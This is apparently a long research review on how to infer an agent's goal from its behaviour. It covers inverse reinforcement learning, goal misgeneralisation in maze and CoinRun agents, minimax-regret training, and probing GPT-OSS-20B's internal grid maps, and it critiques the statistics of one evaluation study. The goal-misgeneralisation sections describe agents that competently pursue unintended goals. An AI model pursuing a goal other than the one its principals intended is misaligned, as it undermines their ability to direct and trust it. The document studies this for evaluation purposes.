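The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies seldom did. An agent that keeps bumping into walls because it miscounts columns also stays in the same state, so it would look more like a random agent to the classifier, even if it was trying hard to reach the goal.

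Xu and Rivera also tried a version of the method on the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others feedback on a single random token per text. A classifier could use the copies' internal activations to tell the two kinds apart, even when a different set of maths problems had been used for the fine-tuning. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as the more goal-directed case because a policy that is optimal for rare rewards usually has to look further ahead. But the copies differed in how they were trained, so the classifier's success doesn't show that either kind was pursuing a goal, or how much of its ability it was using.

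## Changing the grid to find out which goal is pursued

The scores so far are based on the assumption that the agent is trying to reach the cell marked G, but the same moves can serve other goals.

Suppose the agent starts at the bottom left of the open 4 by 4 map, goes up three times and right three times, and stops at the top right. If it was heading for a single cell by a shortest path, each move narrows down which one. After the first move, the goal can't be in the bottom row, which leaves 12 of the 16 cells. After the third, only the 4 cells in the top row are left, and after the sixth only (1,4). A whole run can therefore identify the cell, but it doesn't show why the agent went there. The agent may have been looking for the letter G. It may also prefer the top right corner, or whichever corner is furthest from where it started. To tell these goals apart, the evaluator has to change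 the map:

| What the agent is after | Start (4,1), G at (1,4) | Start (4,1), G at (4,4) | Start (1,1), G at (4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell marked G | ends at (1,4) | ends at (4,4) | ends at (4,1) |
| The top right corner | ends at (1,4) | ends at (1,4) | ends at (1,4) |
| The corner furthest from the start | ends at (1,4) | ends at (1,4) | ends at (4,4) |

Moving G alone separates the first agent from the other two. Moving the start as well separates all three in a single run.

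### Working backwards from moves to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. The observer knows the environment, watches an agent that behaves optimally, and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour optimal. Each choice adds a constraint, since the chosen move must be worth at least as much as the alternatives. Infinitely many sets of rewards usually satisfy all the constraints.

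*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent does, so an observer can ignore such differences. An agent that values all states equally is a special case because it can behave in any way, including like an agent with a goal, so no number of experiments can rule it out.

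The remaining ambiguity comes from the choice of experiment. In one example, an agent in a small grid always takes the shortest path to a cell x. It may care only about x, or it may also place a smaller value on another cell, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. A second arrangement of walls shows that y matters to the agent. A third shows that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11. With the discount of 0.8 used in the simulations, y would have to be worth at least 0.21 times as much as x, because arriving seven steps later multiplies a reward by 0.8⁷, or about 0.21.

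If the observer can build any environment from a given set of states, Amin and Singh show how to recover the rewards as precisely as desired, up to the choice of units:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or switch to the partner state. Its choice shows which of the two it values more, or that it values them equally. Repeat with the preferred states until only the best one is left, and find the worst in the same way.
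2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or accept a gamble between the worst state and the best. Adjust the odds, halving the remaining range each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. The odds then give the value of that state on a scale from worst to best.

For 16 cells, this method needs four environments to find the best cell, four to find the worst, and seven to place the rest to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifteen environments are enough because each one tests many cells at once, provided the observer can see what the agent would do in every cell.

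An evaluator with a grid has less freedom, because walls can lengthen or block a route but can't offer the agent a gamble. Amin and Singh simulated this case with 10 by 10 mazes in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, even their best estimate was wrong by more than 5 for at least one cell. The evaluator can reduce this ambiguity by observing the agent in several mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it can. Amin and Singh prove that this method needs only modestly more mazes than the best possible plan. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a setting in which a human acts alongside the agent and can help to resolve what the rewards are, but points out that the ambiguity remains if there is only one task.

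These results depend on the agent acting optimally, understanding each new environment perfectly and keeping the same rewards in all of them. Arghal and colleagues consider this unlikely for agents based on language models. If an agent misjudges distances and steps back and forth between two cells on its way to G, an observer who assumes every move is optimal will conclude that it values those two cells. Methods based on soft-optimal policies, like the one MacDermott and colleagues use to score goal-directedness, allow for mistakes, but they require the observer to assume something about how the agent makes them.

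### Moving the goal from its usual place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known demonstration that an agent can keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained neural networks, which saw an image of the maze, to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes for a reward when it reached a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers then put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. It still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, so it had learned to navigate but had not learned the intended goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new setting.

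In another version, the training reward was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the mouse could not learn to go to a fixed location instead. Training did not distinguish whether the colour or the shape mattered. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

A third experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits a goal of moving right rather than reaching the wall.

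These agents are clearly competent, but in less obvious cases an evaluator needs a way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. The researchers tested one method on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid, comparing two explanations of each path. In the first, an agent heads for some cell, with occasional random moves. In the second, a simple device follows a fixed rule for responding to whatever is directly in front of it. The first explanation had a probability of 99.99% when a path led to the goal's old location, and 7% when the mover had memorised only one route and so mostly wandered at random. The evaluator doesn't need to know the goal in advance but does need a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

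### One goal or several?

The mouse's goal was less simple than "go to the corner" when the cheese's position had varied more in training. Langosco and colleagues had also trained networks with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested the network trained with a 5 by 5 region in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside this region and the mouse had to choose at some point between the way to the cheese and the way to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. The networks trained with a 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 corner.

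Mini and colleagues could partly predict which way the mouse would go. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model raised this to 82.4%, removing more than a third of the errors, using only three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the choice point to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese

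The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

The x and y example suggests another description, in which the agent has a single set of rewards and values both the cheese and the corner. Such an agent would also choose according to how far away they are. The third distance could distinguish the two accounts, because this agent's choice should depend on how many steps the cheese is from the choice point, not on how close it looks. But the evidence is weak, because the two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated and leaving out either one lowers the model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Mini and colleagues are also more cautious about the straight-line distance than about the number of steps.

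They also found eleven channels in the network whose activity followed the position of the cheese. Raising a single value in one of these channels often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, without further training. The network therefore still represented the cheese's location, even though the mouse often passed the cheese up.

### How rare can the telling mazes be?

The usual remedy is to vary the training environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share may not be enough. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the reward available on average. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible average can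 therefore produce this agent.

They propose training on the mazes where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got in that maze. If the agent ignores the cheese, training concentrates on mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must do nearly as well as possible under any later mix of the same mazes.

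In tests on fully visible 15 by 15 grids, standard training produced agents that went to the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods tested avoided this at 1%. The strongest method, which could edit mazes and was given the highest possible reward in each, still produced agents that pursued the intended goal in three tasks when only one training maze in 100,000 separated the two goals. But in a task with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate the highest possible reward did worse than standard training. High rewards were hard to obtain in the mazes that separated the two goals, so the method underestimated the regret there.

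If two goals require different moves on only 1% of random grids, a test set of 300 will contain about three such grids, and an agent with the wrong goal will look nearly perfect. It is better to search for grids where the moves differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simple check that works for any agent. They keep the walls and starting cell of one maze fixed, move the cheese through 122 positions, and colour each position by how well the agent does. An agent that wants to reach the corner does well only when the cheese is near that corner.

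GPT-OSS-20B gets its goal from the prompt rather than from maze training. Its perfect accuracy on open grids rules out a fixed preference for one corner, but a weaker preference for certain directions or layouts could still affect its moves when walls are in the way.

### Changes that keep the difficulty the same

To look for such preferences, Arghal and colleagues changed each of their 300 grids in four ways that preserve its size, wall density and shortest path length. They compared the agent's results on the original grid and the changed one. The table shows what each change does to the open 4 by 4 map with the start at (4,1) and the goal at (1,4), and lists the p-values from their tests.

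| Change | New start and goal | Success rate, p-value | Accuracy, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (here left to right) | (4,4) and (1,1) | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Rotation by 90° (here clockwise) | (1,1) and (4,4) | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Transposition (rows become columns) | (1,4) and (4,1) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Swapping start and goal | (1,4) and (4,1) | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Transposition and the swap look identical here only because the map has no inner walls, which transposition would move and a swap would not.

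They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size and checks whether positive or negative ones dominate. None of the differences was statistically significant. The lowest of the eight p-values, 0.18, is unremarkable, because if there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the lowest would be about 0.11 on average.

This doesn't prove that the agent does equally well on both versions. A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a small one. Suppose the difference in accuracy between paired grids has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 300 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would extend 1.7 points either way, so the test could easily miss a true difference of one point. Some pairs also provide very little information. The agent's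 accuracy on the 50 open grids was 100%, and if it was also perfect on the changed versions, the usual form of the test discards those pairs. To support a claim of equality, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say two points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that distance of zero.

The evaluator could also order the grids in each pair so that a habit, such as favouring UP and RIGHT, doesn't average out. If the goal is above and to the right of the start in one grid, swapping the start and goal puts it below and to the left in the other. For these pairs, the evaluator can subtract the accuracy on the below-left grid from the accuracy on the above-right grid, regardless of which was the original. The habit then shifts every difference in the same direction. The existing runs should be enough for this.

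The swap also needs extra care in scoring. After a reflection, rotation or transposition, the evaluator can transform the old optimal policy along with the map. After a left-to-right reflection, for example, every RIGHT becomes LEFT. Arghal and colleagues describe this procedure for all their changes, but it can't work for a swap, because the distances now run to a different cell. Here is the earlier map with a wall at (2,4), after swapping the start and the goal:

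```
  0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ A #
2 # _ _ _ # #
3 # _ _ _ _ #
4 # G _ _ _ #
5 # # # # # #
```

Before the swap, the only optimal move at (3,4) was LEFT, to get around the wall. Now LEFT and DOWN are both optimal. The old policy would miss DOWN, and reversing it would give RIGHT, into the outer wall, so the evaluator has to make a new distance map from the new goal. The researchers presumably did this, since scoring against the wrong policy would have made accuracy drop sharply after the swap.

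A swap doesn't preserve every kind of difficulty. The agent had two good first moves on the original map but has only one after the swap. In a maze, it may meet the dead ends at the beginning of its route instead of near the end.

### Keys and doors

All these changes keep G as the only object of interest. Arghal and colleagues then added keys to three kinds of grid. In the first, the agent needs the key to open a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. In the second, there is a key but no door. In the third, two paths to the goal are equally short, and a useless key lies on one of them. They compared this third grid with the same grid without the key.

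| | Key needed | Useless key | Two paths, key on one | Two paths, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs in which the agent took the key | 100% | 17.0% | 67.3% | – |
| Share of wrong moves that went towards the key | – | 75.0% | – | – |

The researchers conclude that the agent handles intermediate goals reliably but that objects resembling goals distract it. They suggest that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interferes with following the instructions.

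The first part is fairly well supported. An agent that visited every key before going to the goal would also succeed whenever the key was needed, but it would take the useless key every time. GPT-OSS-20B left the useless key in 83% of runs. However, the prompt tells the agent to get the key, go to the door, then continue to the goal. The agent showed that it could follow this plan, which is easier than working out for itself that it needed a key.

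The prompt also complicates the second part. The researchers print a single prompt for all these grids, which says that the key can unlock doors, how to pick it up, and, at every move, whether the agent is carrying one. If they used it unchanged on the grids without a door, the agent read several sentences about a key that had no use. Taking the key was still a mistake when it lengthened the route, because the prompt tells the agent to take the fewest steps and to fetch the key if a door is in the way. But the prompt itself may have drawn attention to the key, even without any influence from video games.

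The 75% figure needs a comparison too. Every move into an open cell brings the agent either closer to the key or further from it, so an agent with no interest in the key would still often approach it by mistake. If the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal, most steps away from the goal lead towards the key. The figure also comes from few moves, since only about 3% of all moves were wrong. If the runs averaged ten moves, there were fewer than 30 wrong moves in total.

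On the grids with two paths, success fell from 75.5% to 71.4%, which matches 74 and 70 successes in 98 pairs of runs. Even if the key had turned four successes into failures and no failures into successes, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. Detecting a real drop of this size with 80% probability would take about 1,800 unpaired runs of each kind. The 1.7-point gain in accuracy is no more convincing, because individual runs vary by about 16 points.

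The preference for the path with the key is stronger evidence. If the agent otherwise chose evenly between the paths, a split at least as uneven as 66 to 32 would occur less than one time in a thousand. But the agent may have favored that path even without the key, and the researchers don't report how often it took the path in the runs without one. They do report that paired runs with and without the key shared on average only 65.6% of their cells, which they attribute to the key. However, two runs on the same grid can differ as much. If the two paths have a fifth of their cells in common and the agent picks one at random each time, its runs will share 60% of their cells on average.

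Taking the key on one of two equally short paths also adds no steps, so it may reveal a secondary preference, like the one for y in Amin and Singh's example, but not a weaker commitment to the goal. The second grid is more informative on this point because the agent sometimes took a longer path than necessary there.

### Finding out why the key attracts the agent

An evaluator could distinguish between the explanations by varying the object and the prompt independently. The object could be either a key or a "dax", a made-up word with no associations with games. The prompt could contain either a long explanation of how the object opens doors or only a statement that it has no effect. No grid would contain a door. The table shows when each explanation predicts that the agent will be drawn to the object.

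| Object and prompt | Associations with keys | Instructions in the prompt | Any unusual symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, with rules for opening doors | yes | yes | yes |
| Key, described as having no effect | yes | no | yes |
| Dax, with rules for opening doors | no | yes | yes |
| Dax, described as having no effect | no | no | yes |

Running the same grids without the object would give the baseline for all four rows, which is how often the agent passes through or moves towards the object's cell when the cell is empty. On the two-path grids, the object should appear on each path equally often. About 105 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a pickup rate of 17% from one of 5%.

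A further test would measure how many extra steps the agent will take to get the key. The evaluator can place the key so that fetching it adds 0, 2, 4 or 6 steps to the route. If the agent picks it up only when this adds no steps, it is just breaking ties between equally short routes. If it still does so at four or six extra steps, getting the key competes with the stated goal. Pickups on these longer detours would also be less likely to result from a simple oversight.

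Training can lead an agent to pursue keys for their own sake, and Langosco and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They rewarded a network for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The researchers could trace the cause because they controlled the training, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what GPT-OSS-20B learned about keys.

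### How far behaviour can reveal a goal

Some critics doubt that even well-chosen grids can reveal what an agent wants. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goals can always be described more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or claim it and eat it later. An evaluator can test some of these distinctions with a new grid, for example by adding a second G or moving G halfway through a run, but one can always add another condition to the goal.

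They also point out that an agent may not fully represent its own goal, like a mouse that learns to find cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. The mouse that chose the yellow gem was a real case of this, which the researchers found by changing the maze. That test worked because they had thought of colour as a possible goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard's third problem involves two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other can't tell whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and each has to reason about the other's reasoning. A grid with a single agent avoids this problem. It also avoids their problem of the missing cheese, as long as the evaluator checks that the goal is reachable. The evaluator must still decide how finely to describe the goal. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system,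 not an objective property of that system. On a grid, this means an evaluator can show that "reach the cell marked G" predicts the agent's moves better than the particular alternatives tested.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's behaviour in a new situation can be impossible to predict even when the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent makes the best choice according to its own model of the world. This is because different models of the world may fit everything the observer has seen.

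In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effectiveness depends on the patient's blood pressure. The observer knows how both treatments turned out in ordinary patients. Another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Two models fit the earlier results equally well, but one predicts that the first treatment will now succeed in 20% of patients and the second in 80%, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. The AI will choose whichever treatment does better under the model it believes, and the observer cannot tell from its past behaviour which model that is.

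Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one choice after a change of this kind. Watching the agent in more environments tightens the limits, which agrees with Amin and Singh on the value of changing the grid. But the observer can't rule out any choice if the agent knows only that something has changed, or if the agent may have a different goal with no known relation to the intended one. If the two goals usually agree, the observer regains some information, though not enough to rule out either treatment in the medical example.

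A fully observable grid removes much of this uncertainty. There is no hidden cause like the patient's unknown characteristics, the rules are the same on every map, and the prompt states the symbols, the moves and the goal. The observer therefore knows what an agent that understood all this would believe, but the agent may not have understood it. Amin and Singh allow the goal to be unknown but assume that the agent knows its environment, while Bellot and colleagues mainly do the reverse. With a language model on a grid, both may be in doubt. If the model goes left from (2,2) on the open map with G at (1,4), it may want something on the left, or it may want G but be wrong about where G is. Moving G to another cell won't distinguish these explanations if the model is wrong about the new location too.

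## Checking moves against the agent's own picture of the grid

An agent may also be wrong about where the walls are. Here is the map with a wall below the goal and the agent at (3,4), next to the same map without the wall:

```
True grid          Without the wall

  0 1 2 3 4 5        0 1 2 3 4 5
0 # # # # # #      0 # # # # # #
1 # _ _ _ G #      1 # _ _ _ G #
2 # _ _ _ # #      2 # _ _ _ _ #
3 # _ _ _ A #      3 # _ _ _ A #
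4 # _ _ _ _ #      4 # _ _ _ _ #
5 # # # # # #      5 # # # # # #
```

As before, LEFT is the only optimal move on the true grid. If the wall weren't there, UP would be the only optimal move, so going up was a reasonable attempt to reach G if the agent's internal picture of the grid lacks the wall.

To find such cases, Arghal and colleagues tried to read GPT-OSS-20B's picture of the grid from its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They call the result a cognitive map, but "decoded map" is a safer name because the decoding method can make its own mistakes.

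### Reading a map from the activations

The researchers used probes, small classifiers that learn to read a piece of information from a model's activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model a grid and record its activations at an early, a middle and a late stage of processing (layers 7, 15 and 23). Do this at the last three tokens before the model starts reasoning, and again at the last three before it answers. These tokens are formatting markers, so none of them stands for a cell of the grid.
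2. Add the coordinates of one cell to the recorded activations.
3. Train the probe to classify that cell as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. The last class lets a single probe handle grids of every size.
4. Apply the trained probe to every cell of a grid and keep the most probable class for each. Together, these classes form the decoded map.

The researchers trained a linear probe, which scores each class with a weighted sum of its inputs, and a two-layer probe, which can pick up more complicated patterns. Their main results come from the two-layer probe at layer 15 of the model, before reasoning.

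This probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, and its accuracy was highest on grids of size 11, at 75.7%. Depending on the grid size, it recognised the agent's cell 72 to 100% of the time and the goal's cell 83 to 99% of the time. But it also put the agent and the goal in several neighbouring cells at once, and it was less reliable at finding walls.

An overall accuracy of 70% is weak evidence for an internal map, because a drawing with a wall around the edge and only open cells inside can score about as well without any information from the model. If every cell counts equally, this drawing would match 223 of the 225 cells in an open room of size 15. In a maze of that size without circular paths, built in the usual way from 49 cells joined by 48 openings, it would still match 151 cells, or 67%. The probe's labels for the agent and the goal are better evidence. On grids of size 15, the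 cells that the probe labelled as the goal were on average 2.33 steps from the true goal, ignoring walls, and those it labelled as the agent were 1.62 steps from the true agent. Two cells picked at random inside such a grid are 8.6 steps apart on average.

The linear probe classified only 39.1% of cells correctly, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. But this probe would have produced a poor map however the model encodes the grid. It takes the row and column as two numbers, each with a fixed weight for every class, so the cells it assigns to a class always form a single block without holes or dents. If it labels both ends of a row as walls, it must also label every cell between them as a wall, so it can't map an open room surrounded by walls. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the agent's row and column directly.

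The researchers similarly probed for the distance to the goal, which is a single number. Before the agent reasoned, the linear probe was off by 3.40 steps on average and the two-layer probe by 3.16, so the simpler probe did nearly as well.

They also varied the probes' layer and training data. On grids of size 11, the middle layer gave the most accurate maps, although the early layer already contained information about the goal. Probes trained on a single grid size were more accurate overall on small grids and put the agent and goal in fewer wrong cells, but on sizes 11 to 15 they missed the true cells much more often.

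### What changes after the model has reasoned

After reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the agent and goal became harder to locate. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in GPT-OSS-20B on a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a door. On states not seen in training, the probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for a random guess among the 39 possible cells. It came within one step of the right cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after, compared with at most 13% for a random guess.

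Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the general layout towards the next move. In support, estimates of the distance to the goal became slightly more accurate after reasoning, while the map became less accurate.

But the map may also be elsewhere. A language model can draw on its activations at every earlier token, so it can look up a wall at the wall's symbol in the prompt without copying the whole map to the markers that the researchers probed. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) found something like this with short texts about families and other relationships. When a text stated that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, the models mostly stored the two links separately and combined them when a question required it, rather than first placing everyone in a single coordinate system.

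If GPT-OSS-20B handles grids in the same way, it may never assemble a complete map at the markers. A blurred decoded map would then show only the information the model had gathered there, which could be much less than it can use. A wall missing from the decoded map could therefore still be one the model can take into account. This is only a possibility, because mazes differ from family relationships.

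### Scoring moves on the decoded map

To score the moves, Arghal and colleagues placed the agent and the goal in their most probable cells and worked out the optimal moves on the decoded map. Accuracy on the decoded map is the share of all moves that are optimal there. The recovery rate considers only the moves that are wrong on the true grid, and is the share of those that are optimal on the decoded map.

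| Grid size | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the decoded map | 90.1% | 88.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Recovery rate | 48.3% | 42.4% | 74.2% | 64.5% | 60.1% |

| Obstacle density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the decoded map | 94.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.4% | 65.8% |
| Recovery rate | – | 88.4% | 82.4% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

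Averaged over the grid sizes, accuracy on the decoded map is 82.5% and the recovery rate is 57.9%. There is no recovery rate at density 0 because the agent made no wrong moves there.

The researchers conclude that a substantial fraction of failures come from inaccurate or fuzzy internal representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness, particularly on small to medium grids with low density. The density figures fit this conclusion, but the two smallest of the five grid sizes have the lowest recovery rates.

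The recovery rate covers only the wrong moves. To see what happens to the right ones, we can divide all the moves on grids of size 15 into four groups:

- On the true grid, 78.7% of moves were optimal and 21.3% were wrong.
- Of the wrong moves, 60.1% were optimal on the decoded map. That is 12.8% of all moves, which leaves 8.5% that were wrong on both.
- In total, 78.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Subtracting the 12.8% leaves 65.7% that were optimal on both.
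- The remaining 13.0% were optimal on the true grid only.

| | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal on the true grid** | 66% | 13% |
| **Wrong on the true grid** | 13% | 8% |

When an evaluator judges moves on the decoded map instead of the true grid, about as many change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The researchers also report a reverse recovery rate, the share of moves wrong on the decoded map that are right on the true grid. At size 15 it is 61.1%, which again implies that 13% of all moves were right only on the true grid. The two rates are less consistent at density 1, where one implies that this share was 13% and the other implies 21%. The researchers may have averaged rates over grids with different numbers of mistakes, which could explain the gap, so these shares are approximate.

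The agent's moves fit the decoded map worse than they fit the true grid, sometimes only slightly, at every size and at every density except 0.4. If the agent were acting on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better. In open rooms, the agent chose an optimal move every time, yet 5.4% of its moves count as mistakes on the decoded map, so whatever guided those moves was more accurate than the map the probe produced. The researchers acknowledge that picking a single cell each for the agent and the goal loses information about the blur around them.

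The paper also reports "agreement", defined as the share of moves that are optimal on both grids. The printed numbers can't match that definition, because the share of moves optimal on both grids can't exceed the accuracy on either one. At size 13, agreement is 79.7%, but accuracy is 79.4% on the true grid and 78.5% on the decoded map. At size 15, agreement is 78.4%, but only about 66% of moves were optimal on both. The average agreement of 84% therefore overstates how often the agent's moves were optimal on both grids.

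### What recovery rate would a wrong map give?

Some wrong moves would be optimal on almost any map. Suppose an evaluator scored each wrong move on the decoded map for a different grid of the same size and density. If goals lie equally often in every direction, the recovery rate would equal the chance level for a random move, calculated earlier as 25% in a maze without loops and up to 46% in an open room.

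At density 0.2, the actual rate of 88.4% is far above this range. At density 1, it is 37.4%, and the comparison is less clear. A probe that misses walls produces a map with more open space than the real maze, so more moves are optimal on it and the chance level rises above 25%. The evaluator would have to run the shuffle to tell whether 37.4% is better than chance.

Beating a shuffled map would show only that the decoded map is related to the right grid, not that errors in the map caused the errors in the moves. The agent described earlier always tries to get closer to the goal's row or column and ignores walls. Erasing every inner wall from the true grid would make all of its wrong moves optimal, for a recovery rate of 100%. This would happen whether the agent had failed to see the walls or had seen and ignored them. A probe that often misses walls will produce a milder version of this effect.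 The effect should be strongest at low densities, where erasing one wall is often enough to open the direct route, and these are the grids with the highest recovery rates.

A stricter baseline would therefore keep the true grid and add errors like the probe's. The evaluator could erase walls and move the agent and goal as often as the probe gets them wrong, regardless of where the agent made mistakes. Only a recovery rate above this baseline would suggest that the decoded map has errors in the same places where the agent makes mistakes. Arghal and colleagues report the recovery rate without either baseline.

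The probe's training adds to the doubt. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that probes trained to predict what is true may confuse what a model believes with what is correct. The map probe learns from the true contents of each cell, so if the model mistakes a wall for an open cell, training still pushes the probe to answer "wall". When the decoded map is wrong about a cell, the probe has therefore failed to predict its true contents, but the model may not have been mistaken about it.

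The researchers also considered accepting a move if it is optimal for any combination of the cells labelled as agent and goal, but they rejected this rule as too loose. Extra candidates never remove acceptable moves, so they can raise accuracy but not lower it. Suppose the agent is at (3,3) on the open 4 by 4 map. If the only candidate for the goal is (1,3), UP is the only acceptable move. If (1,2) and (1,4) are candidates too, LEFT and RIGHT are also acceptable, and an agent moving at random would score 75% instead of 25%.

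Okcu and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each possible state by its decoded probability and looking for the single move that is best on average. This takes uncertainty about the state into account, but the agent still has to choose well.

### Changing the activations to see whether the move changes

So far the evidence is correlational. Activation patching can test whether activations influence the move by copying them from a run on one grid into a run on another. Arghal and colleagues did this with pairs of size-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The two grids in a pair had no optimal move in common, and the agent had chosen an optimal move on both. If the patched information controlled the decision, the agent should have switched to the move it had chosen on the grid the activations came from.

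They patched four places: the whole printed grid, only the cells that differed, the markers before reasoning and the markers after it. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 runs, but patching all layers together always did. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

The single-layer tests included layer 15 at the markers before reasoning, where the researchers had decoded the map, so the patching results don't support the idea that this map guides the agent. They don't rule it out either, because the model could still read the original grid from unpatched layers and tokens. The researchers think the information is spread across layers. The success of the all-layer patches is weak evidence for this, at least where they covered the whole printed grid, because replacing all of those activations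 is almost the same as giving the model the other prompt.

Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble steering the model through its activations. They edited the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning. Adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same strength. Replacing all the activations at these tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

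Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the action that matched the reasoning and 13 to 17% to the action that matched the prompt. An evaluator trying to find out what picture of the grid a move was based on should therefore read the reasoning text too. For example, if the reasoning wrongly describes (2,4) as open, that error may explain a move up better than a blurred decoded map does.

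### Maps in small models trained on grids and streets

In smaller models, researchers have shown that a decoded map influences the moves. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a model trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. They could decode 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations at a single layer to indicate a different intersection next to the goal. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model's next move was the one that led from the new intersection to the goal. The model never made that move without the edit, and it made it in 8% of cases when the edit indicated a random intersection.

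Even with this map, the model took a nonexistent turn on 8.5% of difficult rides. The map was sound, but the model's signal for its current position became weak and noisy far into a long ride, so the model moved as if it were somewhere else. The direction of the goal had its own signal. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant goals.

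An evaluator could make the same distinctions on a grid by calculating the recovery rate three times, each time taking one part (the agent's position, the goal's position or the walls) from the decoded map and the other two from the true grid. If nearly all the recovery came from the walls, the baseline with randomly erased walls would matter most.

Good navigation doesn't require a map of this kind. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained small models on a million 4 by 4 grids each. One model learned to continue random walks. By its middle layers it had developed something like a coordinate system, and from layer 8 on it no longer needed the record of past directions to complete a loop. Another learned to give shortest paths after reading a walk that visited every cell once. It solved this task perfectly, but its activations for cells on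 opposite sides of the grid's central axis were nearly identical, and it depended on the directions in the text throughout. It succeeded only 3.6% of the time when it had to cross a 5 by 5 grid from edge to edge.

Beckmann and colleagues found a similar difference. In a model of the same size trained on noisy versions of shortest paths, they could decode only 17.1% of intersections to the same standard, though that model still had a working signal for the direction of the goal.

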